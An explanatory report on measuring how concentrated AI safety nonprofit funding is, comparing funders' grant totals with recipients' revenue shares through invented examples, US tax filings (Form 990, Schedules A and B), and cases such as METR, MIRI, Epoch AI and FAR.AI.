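# Measuring AI Safety Funding Concentration from the Recipients' Accounts

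## Two ways to count the same money

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at keeping advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm, whether through accidents, misuse or systems that act against their operators' wishes. AI companies do some of this work, but much of the rest happens at nonprofits that rely on donations, and a few donors supply a large part of the money. Funding concentration is the extent to which a field's money comes from few sources.

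Most estimates of AI safety funding concentration add up the grants that funders report and calculate each funder's share of the total. Another method starts with the organizations that receive the money and calculates how much of each one's income comes from each source. Both methods count the same payments, but they can give very different estimates of concentration because a funder's share of all grants can differ from its share of a particular organization's income.

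### The organizations and their income

Here, an AI safety organization is one with its own budget whose main work is reducing the risks of advanced AI. This excludes AI companies, which pay for their safety teams out of general funds. It includes research nonprofits such as FAR.AI and Redwood Research; evaluators such as Apollo Research, which test AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour; policy institutes such as the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance; and training programmes such as MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors, and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses.

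Some recipients are hard to measure this way. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), an essay by the field's largest philanthropic funder, lists the think tanks RAND and the Center for a New American Security among the funder's grantees. Both work on many subjects besides AI. A grant that paid for all of RAND's work on AI could still be a small share of RAND's revenue, so an analyst who counts RAND as a whole will find almost no dependence on AI safety donors, even if the AI staff could not continue without them. Another grantee, Theorem, began as a research nonprofit and is now a venture-backed startup. Its investors' money buys equity, so it does not count as revenue.

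These organizations' accounts show five kinds of income. Foundations and pooled funds make grants, either for general support or for a particular project. Individuals make gifts. Companies and governments pay for work under contract, as when an AI developer hires an evaluator to test a model before release. Organizations also collect fees for courses, events and services. Lightcone Commons, for instance, which runs grant rounds for donors, charges 5 percent on top of the grants, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of the field's funders. Investment income is mostly interest on reserves. Support in kind fits none of the five very well. In October 2026, for example, the chipmaker Nvidia committed computing capacity with a stated value of $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. A recipient has to put a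 price on its share before counting it as income.

An organization's revenue composition is the breakdown of its yearly income by source. Concentration depends more on who pays than on the kind of payment. An organization funded entirely by grants may have thirty donors, while one that looks diversified because it has both grants and contracts may have only two payers.

### One grant, two records

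In an invented example, the Alder Foundation makes a one-year grant of $1.2 million in March 2025 to Northgate, a small evaluator of AI models.

Alder lists its grant to Northgate in its public grants database with the date, recipient, purpose and amount. An analyst adds it to every other AI safety grant that Alder and its fellow funders report for 2025. The sum is a donor-side total, an estimate of the field's funding based on what funders report. If Alder reports $90 million and all funders together report $300 million, Alder provides 30 percent of the field's reported funding. Northgate's grant is 0.4 percent of the total and hardly affects Alder's share.

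Northgate's bookkeeper records the same $1.2 million in a list of Northgate's revenue. Northgate also received $300,000 from individuals, $350,000 under a contract with an AI company, $100,000 in workshop fees and $50,000 in interest, so its revenue for 2025 was $2 million. Alder provided 60 percent of it. This is Northgate's top-funder share, the fraction of an organization's revenue that comes from its largest funder over a stated period. A recipient-side measure estimates funding concentration from the revenue of the organizations that receive the money. An analyst calculates the top-funder share for each organization in a sample and reports how the shares are distributed.

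In symbols, let r(i, j) be what organization i receives from funder j in a year, and let R(i) be all of organization i's revenue. Then:

- funder j's share of the field = the sum of r(i, j) over all organizations, divided by the sum of r(i, j) over all organizations and all funders;
- organization i's top-funder share = the largest r(i, j), divided by R(i).

The donor-side calculation adds up funding across organizations and then divides once, while the recipient-side calculation divides within each organization and then compares the results. The denominators also differ, because R(i) includes Northgate's contract, fees and interest, which appear in no foundation's database. Most of the individual gifts are probably missing from those databases too.

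A donor and a recipient may classify the same payment differently. Coefficient Giving explains in *Our Process for Publishing Grants* that it may also publish contracts, especially those with "grant-like" purposes such as research that anyone can use. The recipient might well record such a payment as contract income.

### What each count is good for

Working out how much of the field's money comes from Alder requires the donor-side total, while working out how many organizations would be in trouble if Alder left requires the recipients' figures. Neither answer is a reliable guide to the other, as a slightly larger made-up example shows. Suppose the whole field consists of one organization with revenue of $80 million and four with $5 million each, for a total of $100 million, and Alder could distribute its money in either of two ways.

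| | To the large organization | To each small organization | Alder's share of the field's money | Organizations that get most of their revenue from Alder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder favours the small | $8m (10% of its revenue) | $4m (80%) | 24% | 4 of 5 |
| Alder favours the large | $60m (75%) | $0.5m (10%) | 62% | 1 of 5 |

In the first row, Alder supplies a modest share of the field's money, but four of the five organizations would have to replace most of their income to survive its exit. In the second, it supplies well over half of the field's money, but its exit would barely affect four of the five. The two measures differ because Alder's share of the field is an average of its shares of the five organizations' income, weighted by each organization's revenue, while the count in the last column weights every organization equally.

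Counting each organization equally can understate how much of the field depends on one donor. If Alder left in the second row, the field would lose 62 percent of its money and presumably a similar share of its jobs, yet only one in five organizations would count as dependent. A recipient-side measure is therefore useful for judging how many separate institutions depend on one donor, but it is a poor guide to how much work does. It also doesn't show whether any organization would fail, which depends on its reserves and on whether other donors would step in.

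### The main funders

Manifund's bulletin profiles the field's funders. The main ones are these:

- Coefficient Giving, which went by the name Open Philanthropy until November 2025, recommends and makes grants mainly with the money of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organizes grant rounds in which invited recommenders help divide the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and since 2026 also money from Moskovitz.
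- Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors on their giving and runs a few funds of its own.
- Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit formerly known as Polaris Ventures, supports work on AI misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems.
- The Astralis Foundation pools the money of more than a dozen donors for work in Europe and Asia.
- The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), which the former BlackRock portfolio manager JueYan Zhang founded in 2023, uses several donors' money to fill urgent gaps.
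- Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, supports academic research, some of it on AI safety.
- The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is starting a programme of grants for "AI resilience".
- The Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026, makes early-stage grants to individuals and new projects.
- Manifund itself lets donors, and "regrantors" with budgets of their own, back projects that post public proposals.

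Company money can reach recipients as grants too. The AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, began in late 2023 as a joint effort of leading AI developers and philanthropic partners, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Some organizations are intermediaries, which receive money from donors and grant it on to others. One example is BlueDot Impact, the course provider, which received a three-year grant from Coefficient in 2025 and by November 2026 had made more than 1,200 small grants of its own.

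When grants pass through intermediaries, an analyst needs a rule for identifying the largest single funder before computing a top-funder share. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists several kinds of entity that pay out the grants its staff recommend: a public charity, a separate social welfare organization, the Good Ventures Foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz, and donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a public charity from which a donor recommends grants. If an organization gets 35 percent of its revenue from Good Ventures and 30 percent from a donor-advised fund, both on Coefficient's recommendation, its top-funder share is 35 percent when the analyst goes by the name on the transfer and 65 percent when the analyst goes by who chose the grants.

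The second reading seems more accurate for Coefficient Giving. Good Ventures has no staff, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Coefficient tells applicants that its external funding partners formally approve grants, but that over 99.5 percent of the grants it has conditionally approved were funded. A recipient that lost Coefficient's support could therefore expect little money from the funders behind it.

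Grouping grants by who chose them can also mislead, because one adviser may direct several donors' money. Coefficient Giving's 2025 essay counted over 20 individual donors whom it advised on significant giving to AI safety, so two grants it recommended may come from different donors. Moskovitz's money now also arrives through SFF. To assess the risk that Moskovitz stops giving, an analyst should trace each grant to its ultimate donor, the person or institution whose money it was before it passed through any intermediary. Grouping grants by adviser is better for assessing the risk that Coefficient changes its priorities.

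Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund (ECF) shows how much the two groupings can differ. Longview's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* reports $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025. Grouped by ultimate donor, that money is highly dispersed, but a grantee would still have recorded a single funder. Longview is now closing the fund, so the grantee stands to lose that single funder.

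Some recipients already limit the share of their funding that comes from one source. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2017), which works on global health and not on AI, reports that support for its operations from Coefficient and Good Ventures is capped at 20 percent of its operating expenses. The cap treats the adviser and the foundation as one funder, and it is measured against expenses, while the top-funder share is measured against revenue. In AI safety, Coefficient writes that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their funding to come from a single source like Good Ventures. It adds that such a target can work as an implicit match, in which each dollar from someone else allows about one more dollar from Good Ventures. This is true for a ceiling of one half, but under a ceiling of 20 percent, a new outside dollar makes room for only 25 cents. The Survival and Flourishing Fund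 also offers pledges to match outside donations, partly to make its grantees' fundraising more robust and independent.

The same Coefficient essay concedes that Coefficient and Good Ventures are "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding", which describes how much donors give in total. The remark about grantees wanting a minority of their funding from one source is about where each grantee's revenue comes from, and the essay gives no figure for how many have achieved this.

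### Why few people count from the recipients' side

Donors' published records make it easy to count the grants they give. Coefficient keeps a database for each of its funds, with the vast majority of the grants the fund has ever made, and usually posts an entry within a few months of the grant. SFF lists the recommendations of each round on one page. The *EA Grants Database* merges the published grants of several funders, and its builder updates it with a script that runs in seconds. In August 2026 Manifund launched a much larger compilation, Trace, which by November covered more than 4,900 grants from over 800 funders. Most of Trace's 25 listed sources are funders' own records or estimates of funders' giving, and one is "Recipient disclosures".

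No comparable set of files exists for the recipients' side. SFF's main round of 2026 recommended grants to 114 organizations. An analyst can read all the names and amounts on a single page, but calculating each grant's share of its recipient's revenue requires 114 sets of accounts from several countries, with different year-ends and different rules about naming donors. Some recipients have no accounts of their own, because SFF accepts projects that operate under another charity's legal umbrella, and such a project's income may be visible only as part of its host's.

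Voluntary announcements by organizations seldom fill the gap. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the research nonprofit names five principal supporters for 2025: Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, SFF, the AI Safety Fund and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. It gives no amount for any of them, so the largest could account for a quarter of the money or nearly all of it. The $30 million also consists of commitments, which may not match a year's revenue. Coefficient has also supported the Georgetown centre, so some of its money may have reached FAR.AI through the centre as well as directly.

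BlueDot's chief executive said in September 2026 that it had raised $71 million in total. Coefficient's 2025 grant of $25.6 million is 36 percent of that, but this is better read as a floor on Coefficient's part of the $71 million than as a top-funder share. The $71 million has no stated period, and Coefficient has given BlueDot more since that grant, including a grant that came with a career-funding programme it handed over to BlueDot in September 2026.

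The missing figures exist in private. Every application to SFF must have its own budget, and SFF says it may show applications to other funders but will not share them further without the applicant's permission. Newer platforms may make some of these figures public. *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes a site where people seeking money keep a public profile focused on funding. The site's first round drew 581 applications, but with grants of $5,000 to $50,000, it mostly reaches projects smaller than the organizations whose dependence is in question.

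Recipients' documents are worth examining partly because they can reveal donors nobody thought to look up. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings among scientists from around the world. Packard has no entry in Manifund's bulletin, so anyone who added up the bulletin's funders would miss both grants. The institute's own accounts should show them.

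## What US tax filings show about an organization's funders

Form 990, the annual return that most US tax-exempt organizations file with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), is a starting point for finding out who funds an American charity. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 990* describe the completed return as generally open to public inspection. Its statement of revenue covers the charity's whole income for the year. Two attachments give more detail on donations. Schedule B lists the large donors, and Schedule A measures how much of the charity's support comes from the public.

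### Income by type

The statement of revenue sorts a year's income into contributions, program service revenue (fees and contracts for the charity's own work), investment income and a few smaller items such as rents and sales. It lists government grants and money from related organizations on separate lines within contributions, but has no field for payers' names.

The tax filings of two AI safety organizations show how much an analyst can learn from these documents. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) is a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, a page in the news organization's database of nonprofit returns, summarizes METR's 2024 filing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded in 2000, works on the dangers of AI that surpasses human intelligence. It posts its 2024 filing, MIRI's *Return of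 Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), on its website.

| 2024 | METR | MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions | $13,603,035 (99.7% of revenue) | $595,907 (38.8%) |
| Program service revenue | $0 | $0 |
| Investment income and gains | $36,120 (0.3%) | $894,015 (58.2%) |
| Other revenue | $0 | $44,991 (2.9%) |
| Total revenue | $13,639,155 | $1,534,913 |
| Total expenses | $8,234,524 | $6,508,701 |

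METR's revenue is almost all contributions, but the revenue statement does not show how many people or institutions gave them. The $13.6 million could have come from a single donor or from a thousand equal donors, so METR's top-funder share for 2024 could be anything from close to zero up to 99.7 percent. The return does show that METR recorded no fees for its work in 2024, so it had no contract income from AI companies that year. It may still have received help in kind. Form 990 excludes donated services and the free use of facilities from revenue, so a company could probably lend an evaluator computing capacity without changing the revenue in the table above.

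The ProPublica summary also combines the separate lines for contributions, so METR's full form is worth checking. The database has no METR return before 2024, and METR's net assets at the end of that year, $5,404,631, exactly equal its surplus for the year. Several of its staff received part of their pay from a related organization. This suggests that 2024 was the first year METR filed for itself. If a parent organization transferred money to it when METR became independent, METR would have recorded the transfer as a contribution, and the parent might be one of its largest funders.

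MIRI's statement is more useful because contributions were only 39 percent of its 2024 revenue, so no single donor could have supplied a larger share. This ceiling makes MIRI look less exposed than it was. MIRI spent more than four times its revenue that year and covered the gap from reserves, and most of its revenue came from investing those reserves. Contributions covered 9 percent of its expenses, the denominator GiveWell uses for its own cap. A charity that is spending down its savings will tend to have a low top-funder share however many donors it has.

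### Large donors, with the names removed

Schedule B has almost exactly the information needed to measure funding concentration. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024), a charity must list the name, address and total contributions of everyone who gave it $5,000 or more during the year, including individuals, governments, companies, foundations and donor-advised funds. A charity that gets at least a third of its support from the public, under the Schedule A test, may list only those who also gave more than 2 percent of the year's contributions. A charity of the same type in its first five years may do the same. For METR in 2024, that threshold would have been about $272,000. The higher threshold doesn't harm the measurement, because donors below it give too little to create any dependence.

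The IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications* explains that a charity generally need not publicly disclose the names or addresses of contributors on its return, with exceptions for private foundations and political organizations. However, the Schedule B instructions require charities to make the rest of the schedule public, including the size of each contribution, "unless it clearly identifies the contributor".

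A list of amounts without names would be enough to calculate the top funder's share. If the largest contribution to Northgate, the invented evaluator with revenue of $2 million, were $1.2 million, an analyst could calculate a share of 60 percent without knowing that the money came from the Alder Foundation. The true share could be higher, though. Two grants that Coefficient Giving recommended, one from Good Ventures and one from a donor-advised fund, would be separate entries, and without names nobody could tell that they belonged together. The schedule also leaves out fees for services, so it would omit a company that was Northgate's largest payer under a contract, although the line for program service revenue shows whether such a payer could exist.

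The copies that are easiest to get lack Schedule B. The IRS leaves it out of its bulk data files for Form 990 and for Form 990-EZ, the shorter version for small organizations, and includes it only for Form 990-PF, the version for private foundations. ProPublica takes its filings from IRS releases, so its copies should have the same gap, although it describes the machine-readable files as complete. GuideStar's copies also lacked the schedule, according to Adler & Colvin's *Exempt organizations can redact donor identifying information from IRS Form 990* (2015), a law firm's client note.

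An analyst can still ask the charity for its returns. Organizations must let people inspect their three most recent returns at their offices during business hours, even if the returns are also online (EY, 2026). Adler & Colvin advise organizations to first remove names, addresses and anything else that might identify a donor, which can include details of a gift of stock. The returns should still show three years of gift amounts. Asking organizations one at a time is slow, but it would be practical for a sample of thirty or forty.

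Some requests would probably fail for the organizations that matter most. Alder publishes its grants, so anyone who saw $1.2 million on Northgate's schedule could find the matching grant in Alder's database. Northgate might therefore withhold the amount, arguing that it clearly identifies Alder. If Northgate released the amount, the analyst could use the database to recover the name, and could then group donors by adviser or by ultimate donor.

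A charity's original application for tax exemption is another possible source, especially for new organizations, because the protection for contributors' names does not cover it. METR seems to be young, so its application may list its first backers.

Researchers have begun to use the unredacted schedules. In *"B" is for "Big Gifts"*, Duquette, Kanter and Karol (2026) analysed the Schedule B filings of US public charities from 2010 to 2023 inside a secured IRS repository. Their data covered about half of all filings in 2010 and nearly all in 2023. They trained a classifier to sort donors by name into individuals, corporations, foundations and governments, because charities do not enter donors' taxpayer numbers on the schedule. For 2023 they counted about $474 billion in large gifts, of which $152 billion came from foundations and donor-advised funds and only $35 billion came directly from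 individuals.

Duquette and colleagues report results by type of donor and type of charity, but anyone with access to the same records could calculate the top funder's share for every public charity that files the schedule. The named funder would often be a vehicle, such as a foundation or donor-advised fund, rather than a person. Duquette and colleagues had to treat foundations and donor-advised funds as one category because the names on the schedule did not reliably distinguish them.

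Funders' own tax filings can also show who gave to an organization. A charity that gives more than $5,000 to another US organization must complete Schedule I, which lists the recipient and the amount, and private foundations list their grants on Form 990-PF. An analyst can search these returns for an organization's name. Manifund seems to do something like this in its Trace database, whose sources include "IRS Form 990 filings" and, separately, the return of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that makes grants for AI safety. The method finds only funders that file in the United States. When a grant comes from a donor-advised fund, the return names the charity that holds the account, not the donor who recommended the grant. When it comes from a private foundation, an analyst can also identify the foundation's donors, because its Schedule B is public and includes their names.

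### The public support percentage

The easily obtained copies of Form 990 include Schedule A, which reports a number that looks like a measure of concentration, the public support percentage. This is the share of a charity's support, over the current year and the four before it, that counts as coming from the public. US law uses it to distinguish public charities from private foundations. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule A (Form 990)*, gifts from a private donor count as public support only up to 2 percent of the charity's total support for the five years. The limit does not apply to government grants or to gifts from other publicly supported charities.

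In symbols, let T be total support over the five years, let C be the gifts and grants within it, and let g(j) be what private donor j gave over the period. Then:

- the excess of donor j = g(j) − 0.02 × T, or zero if that is negative;
- the public support percentage = (C − the sum of all the excesses) ÷ T.

The total T differs from revenue. It includes investment income such as interest, dividends and rents, but excludes gains on the sale of assets and income from fees or contracts for the charity's own work, such as Northgate's $350,000 contract with an AI company and its $100,000 in workshop fees. The 2 percent limit applies jointly to a donor, the donor's spouse, certain other relatives and companies they control, so a couple cannot double their allowance by giving separately.

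Another invented charity, Fenwick, has total support of $20 million over five years. One private foundation gave $16 million, four private donors gave $0.5 million each, and small donors gave $2 million. The limit for each donor is 2 percent of $20 million, or $0.4 million. The foundation's gift counts as $0.4 million, the four donors' gifts count as $1.6 million together, and the small gifts count in full. Public support is $4 million, or 20 percent of total support.

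If the people behind the foundation had instead put the $16 million into a donor-advised fund at a large public charity and recommended that the charity pass it on to Fenwick, the charity would be the donor for tax purposes. As a publicly supported body, it would be exempt from the limit, so the whole $16 million would count as public support. Fenwick's public support would be $19.6 million, or 98 percent of its total support, even though it would still depend on the same people for four fifths of that total.

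The table gives these two cases and three more, each with $20 million received over five years.

| How the money reaches Fenwick | Public support percentage | Largest ultimate donor's share of the $20m |
|---|---|---|
| $16m from one private foundation, the rest as above | 20% | 80% |
| The same $16m through a donor-advised fund | 98% | 80% |
| $8m from the foundation and $8m through the donor-advised fund, from the same people | 60% | 80% |
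| The foundation's $16m as an "unusual grant" | 58% | 80% |
| Ten unconnected private foundations, $2m each | 20% | 10% |

An unusual grant is a large, unexpected gift from a disinterested donor that is big enough to endanger the charity's public status. The charity leaves it out of the calculation. Total support then shrinks to $4 million and the limit to $80,000, so Fenwick's 58 percent covers only the small part of its money that came from elsewhere. A foundation grant renewed every few years would have trouble meeting the definition. An analyst should still check the notes to Schedule A, where the charity has to list the amount of each unusual grant without the donor's name.

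The row with ten foundations has the opposite problem, a low percentage without a dominant donor. Ten donors who each give a tenth of Fenwick's support produce a figure of 20 percent, about the same as a single foundation that gives four fifths of it, because the formula adds up the excesses regardless of how many donors they came from. A low percentage shows that large private donors supply most of the support, while a high one may only mean that the large donors gave through a public charity.

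Donor-advised funds still had this effect in 2026. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule A (Form 990)* (2026) covers the 2025 tax year, and its typeset version is dated 14 January 2026. Its passage on the 2 percent limit exempts gifts from publicly supported charities and does not tell filers to trace a donor-advised fund's gift to the person who advised it. The section on new developments covers supporting organizations, which are charities that exist to serve other charities. EY described changes to the same rules in March.

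Coefficient Giving's grants reach AI safety organizations through several kinds of entity, which affects how much of each grant counts as public support. A grant from Good Ventures, a private foundation, would run into the 2 percent limit, while the same grant from a donor-advised fund would normally count in full. An organization's public support percentage could therefore rise or fall by tens of points depending on which entity made the transfer, even if the same people chose the grant and supplied the money.

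### Below one third

Under this formula, a charity that gets at least a third of its support from the public qualifies as publicly supported for that year and the next. A charity that gets between a tenth and a third can still qualify if its circumstances show that it is public in character. The IRS considers, among other things, whether the charity continuously seeks money from the public, governments or other public charities, and whether its board represents broad public interests. Fenwick, at 20 percent, would have to explain in writing on the schedule why it qualifies.

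A charity that gets less than a tenth of its support from the public cannot qualify as a public charity under the facts-and-circumstances test. It may try a second test, which counts fees from its charitable work as well as gifts and might suit an evaluator with many clients. If it fails both and fits no other category of public charity, it becomes a private foundation for filing purposes and must file Form 990-PF, with a Schedule B that publicly names its donors. The charities that depend most heavily and plainly on one private donor would thus be the easiest to measure, but they would no longer file Form 990, so anyone who collected percentages from Schedule A alone would miss them.

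Few charities are likely to let that happen. The law gives an organization in Fenwick's position a strong reason either to ask its foundation to give through a donor-advised fund or to look for small donors. Asking the foundation is usually much less work.

### MIRI's percentage

Many AI safety organizations don't report a public support percentage, because a charity ticks a box instead of giving one during its first five tax years. On returns for 2024, the figure is blank for any charity whose first tax year was 2020 or later. If METR's first tax year was 2024, its first published figure will be on its return for 2029, which it may not file until late 2030.

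MIRI is old enough to have a public support percentage, which it reported as 66.13 percent for 2024 and 74.27 percent for 2023. Its total support for 2020 to 2024 was $18,068,990, of which $16,327,484 was gifts and grants. Private donors' gifts above the 2 percent limit came to $4,378,600, which leaves $11,948,884 of public support. The eight-point fall between the two years is weak evidence about MIRI's donors in 2024, whose gifts were only 3 percent of the five-year total. The 2024 calculation also dropped 2019, which may have affected the percentage as much as adding 2024 did.

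MIRI's figures put a ceiling on any single private donor's share. The limit was 2 percent of $18.07 million, or about $361,000. If the entire excess came from one donor, that donor gave $4,378,600 plus the $361,000 that counted, or about $4.74 million, which is 26 percent of five-year support. If several donors contributed to the excess, each gave less than that. Similarly, for any charity that reports a public support percentage, the largest private donor's share of support is at most C ÷ T, minus that percentage, plus 2 percentage points. For Fenwick with its one private foundation, the ceiling is 100 − 20 + 2, or 82 percent, and the true share is 80 percent.

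The ceiling is much weaker for donors the limit does not cover. Private donors must have given MIRI at least $4.74 million to produce the excess. A single public charity that manages donor-advised funds could therefore have given up to $11.6 million, or 64 percent of MIRI's support. One person giving both privately and through a donor-advised fund could have supplied all the gifts, which were 90 percent of support. The return contains no evidence that this happened, but Schedule A does not rule it out.

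Charities hold a better figure in their own records. The IRS tells each one to keep, but not file, a list of every private donor whose gifts over the five years exceeded the 2 percent limit, with the amount for each year. In the IRS's example, total support is $600,000 and the largest donor listed, "XYZ Foundation", gave $80,000, or 13 percent. An organization willing to disclose its largest private donor's five-year share could work it out in a minute. The list omits governments and publicly supported charities, so a donor-advised fund would again be missing.

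### Missing organizations and late returns

Form 990 covers only part of the field. Organizations outside the United States, including the Simon Institute in Geneva and most European groups, generally file nothing with the IRS. Companies such as Theorem do not file the form either. Public universities are also exempt, as Duquette and colleagues note, so a safety group at a state university has no Form 990 to examine. Private universities file as a whole, so Georgetown University's filing does not distinguish donors to its Center for Security and Emerging Technology from its other donors.

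Projects that are legally part of another charity are hidden in the same way, and they can also distort the host's figures. If a host had forty projects that each depended on a different donor, its top-funder share would be low even though each project's share would be high.

According to ProPublica, organizations with less than $200,000 in revenue and less than $500,000 in assets file the shorter Form 990-EZ, and those with less than $50,000 in revenue send only an electronic postcard, which ProPublica's database omits. Social welfare organizations, the legal form that many advocacy groups take, do file, but they don't have to give their contributors' names even to the IRS, and they write "N/A" where a charity would list them.

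A sample drawn from Form 990 filings leans towards larger, longer-established American charities. It probably understates how common dependence on a single funder is, because a small project on its first grant is likely to have one funder and no filed return, though the direction of the error is hard to prove.

The returns also appear long after the year they cover. A charity whose year ends in December has until the middle of May to file and can get another six months on request. MIRI signed its 2024 return on 7 November 2025. According to the data vendor Cause IQ, the IRS received the 2023 return of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group in San Francisco, on 15 November 2024, the extended deadline. Cause IQ posted the figures on 9 January 2025.

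The IRS then has to release the returns it receives, which it has not always done promptly. The Aspen Institute's *IRS Comments 2025 Form 990 Series* (2025) describes a period when the public waited months or even years for returns that charities had filed on time. The institute, a US policy organization, credited the IRS with regularly releasing machine-readable files since then, but complained that the bulk PDF files were unavailable.

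Audited accounts can come out sooner than tax returns. MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2025* covers the year after the latest return discussed here and puts net assets at $12.4 million at the end of 2025, down from $15.2 million a year earlier. For most organizations, though, an analyst working in the autumn of 2026 will have a return for 2024 at best, with a public support percentage that counts gifts from as early as January 2020. Northgate's $1.2 million would probably have appeared in Alder's grants database by the summer of 2025, but Northgate could wait until November 2026 to report it, twenty months after the money arrived.

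## What organizations publish or report about their own funding

A grant can take nearly two years to appear on a US tax return, and the public copy usually omits the donor's name. The recipient can publish the name and amount as soon as the money arrives, and some AI safety organizations do, but no rule sets what a donor list on a website must contain.

| Source | Names large donors? | Gives amounts? | Who checks it |
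|---|---|---|---|
| Donor list on a website | Usually | Sometimes | Nobody outside the organization |
| Annual report | Often | Usually totals by type of donor | Nobody, unless it includes audited accounts |
| US audited accounts | Seldom | Percentages for the largest donors | An independent auditor |
| UK charity accounts | Sometimes | Income by type and by restricted fund | An auditor or independent examiner |
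| EU Transparency Register | Yes, above a tenth of the budget | Yes | The register's secretariat, in part |
| Fundraising post | Selectively | Budget and target, seldom past income | Nobody outside the organization |
| Survey | Seldom in published results | Depends on the questions | The researchers |

### Epoch AI's donor list

Epoch AI is a research nonprofit that collects data on AI trends and runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems for AI models. It describes itself as neutral on whether AI progress is good, so a strict definition of an AI safety organization might exclude it. It is still a useful case because the field's main funders support it and it publishes more about them than most of its peers.

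Epoch AI's *Funders*, as it stood on 17 November 2026, lists donations of $70,000 or more, with the month of each gift and the amount of all but one. The gifts with listed amounts total $50.1 million since June 2022. Coefficient Giving provided $47.8 million of that, or about 96 percent.

| Year of gift | Coefficient Giving | Other itemized gifts | Coefficient's share of itemized gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
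| 2022 | $1,960,000 | $0 | 100% |
| 2023 | $7,111,123 | $100,000 | 99% |
| 2024 | $4,132,488 | $80,000 | 98% |
| 2025 | $8,570,000 | $1,385,000 | 86% |
| 2026, to 17 November | $26,072,096 | $646,000 | 98% |
| Total | $47,845,707 | $2,211,000 | 96% |

A $22.7 million grant in October 2026 makes up 45 percent of the itemized funding. Without it, Coefficient's share would still be 92 percent. Epoch had its widest spread of donors in 2025, when five funders besides Coefficient gave between $85,000 and $600,000 each, but Coefficient gave about fourteen times as much as the next largest donor.

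Epoch's list is better than a tax return at identifying ultimate donors. It lists a $600,000 gift from January 2025 under Jaan Tallinn's name, with a note that the money came from a donor-advised fund. Schedule B would normally name only the charity that holds the fund. Epoch also lists a $200,000 gift from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made through Manifund.

Regrouping the list by original donor changes little. Tallinn is also the main source of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money, and the fund gave Epoch $646,000 in 2026. If all of that was his, he provided $1.2 million in total, or 2.5 percent of the itemized gifts. Some of it may have come from Dustin Moskovitz, who joined the fund's donors that year. That would make Moskovitz's share slightly larger than Coefficient's grants alone imply.

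These percentages are shares of itemized gifts, and a top-funder share needs all of Epoch's revenue as its denominator. Four kinds of income are missing:

- Gifts under $70,000. Epoch acknowledges smaller donations from individuals but gives no total for them.
- A gift from Schmidt Sciences in December 2025 for a pilot of FrontierMath: Open Problems. Epoch names the donor, month and purpose but not the amount.
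- Paid work. Epoch lists engagements with 13 organizations, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Anthropic, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the EU's AI Office. It gives no values and may omit engagements under $30,000.
- Investment gains. Epoch holds some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks.

All four would lower Coefficient's share of revenue. An analyst can't tell by how much, but can calculate how much omitted income would bring the share below a threshold for dependence, such as 80 percent. If C is Coefficient's gifts, L is all itemized gifts, and t is the threshold, the omitted income must exceed C ÷ t − L.

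| Period | Omitted income needed to bring Coefficient below 80% | Omitted income needed to bring it below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.76m | $7.2m |
| June 2022 to November 2026 | $9.8m | $45.6m |

Only a large amount of unlisted income would substantially lower Coefficient's share for the whole period. For 2025 alone, whether unlisted income matters depends on the threshold. Eleven of the listed organizations had engagements whose dates include 2025. If they paid an average of $69,000 that year, Coefficient's share would drop below 80 percent even if the Schmidt gift were tiny. An average that high is quite plausible, because Epoch aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants. For the share to fall below 50 percent, the omitted income would have to exceed $7 million, an amount equal to most of another Coefficient grant.

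Epoch also writes that most of its funding comes from grants and donations. If that was true in 2025, its total revenue was less than twice its gifts, and Coefficient's share of revenue was between 43 and 86 percent, ignoring the unlisted gifts. Epoch was probably "dependent at 50 percent" in 2025, and there is about an even chance that it was "dependent at 80 percent."

No one outside Epoch vouches for the list, but the most important entries can be checked against Coefficient's grants database. AI companies have no such database for their contracts, so only Epoch's accounts or the company involved could supply the missing values.

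Annual reports tend to contain less than this. No general US rule requires nonprofits to publish one, and a typical report thanks donors by name and separately divides income by type. Northgate, the invented evaluator that got $1.2 million of its $2 million from the Alder Foundation, could truthfully print a chart with "foundations" at 60 percent and a page thanking Alder and forty individuals. A reader would learn that no foundation gave more than 60 percent, but might assume that several foundations together gave that amount.

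### Names without amounts

A prominent example is FAR.AI's January 2026 announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, which names the organization's five principal supporters but not how much each gave. FAR.AI attributes its 2025 commitments to "a diverse group of leading organizations" and argues that diversified funding will help it cope with changes in the funding environment.

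Some of the amounts appear in the funder's records. Good Ventures' *FAR.AI* (2025) lists a two-year grant of $6,650,000, made in April 2025 on Coefficient's recommendation, for FAR.AI's events and other work to build the field. That is 22 percent of $30 million. Good Ventures also lists a two-year grant of $2,420,253 for communications and outreach. Together the two grants would be 30 percent, if the second belongs to the same year.

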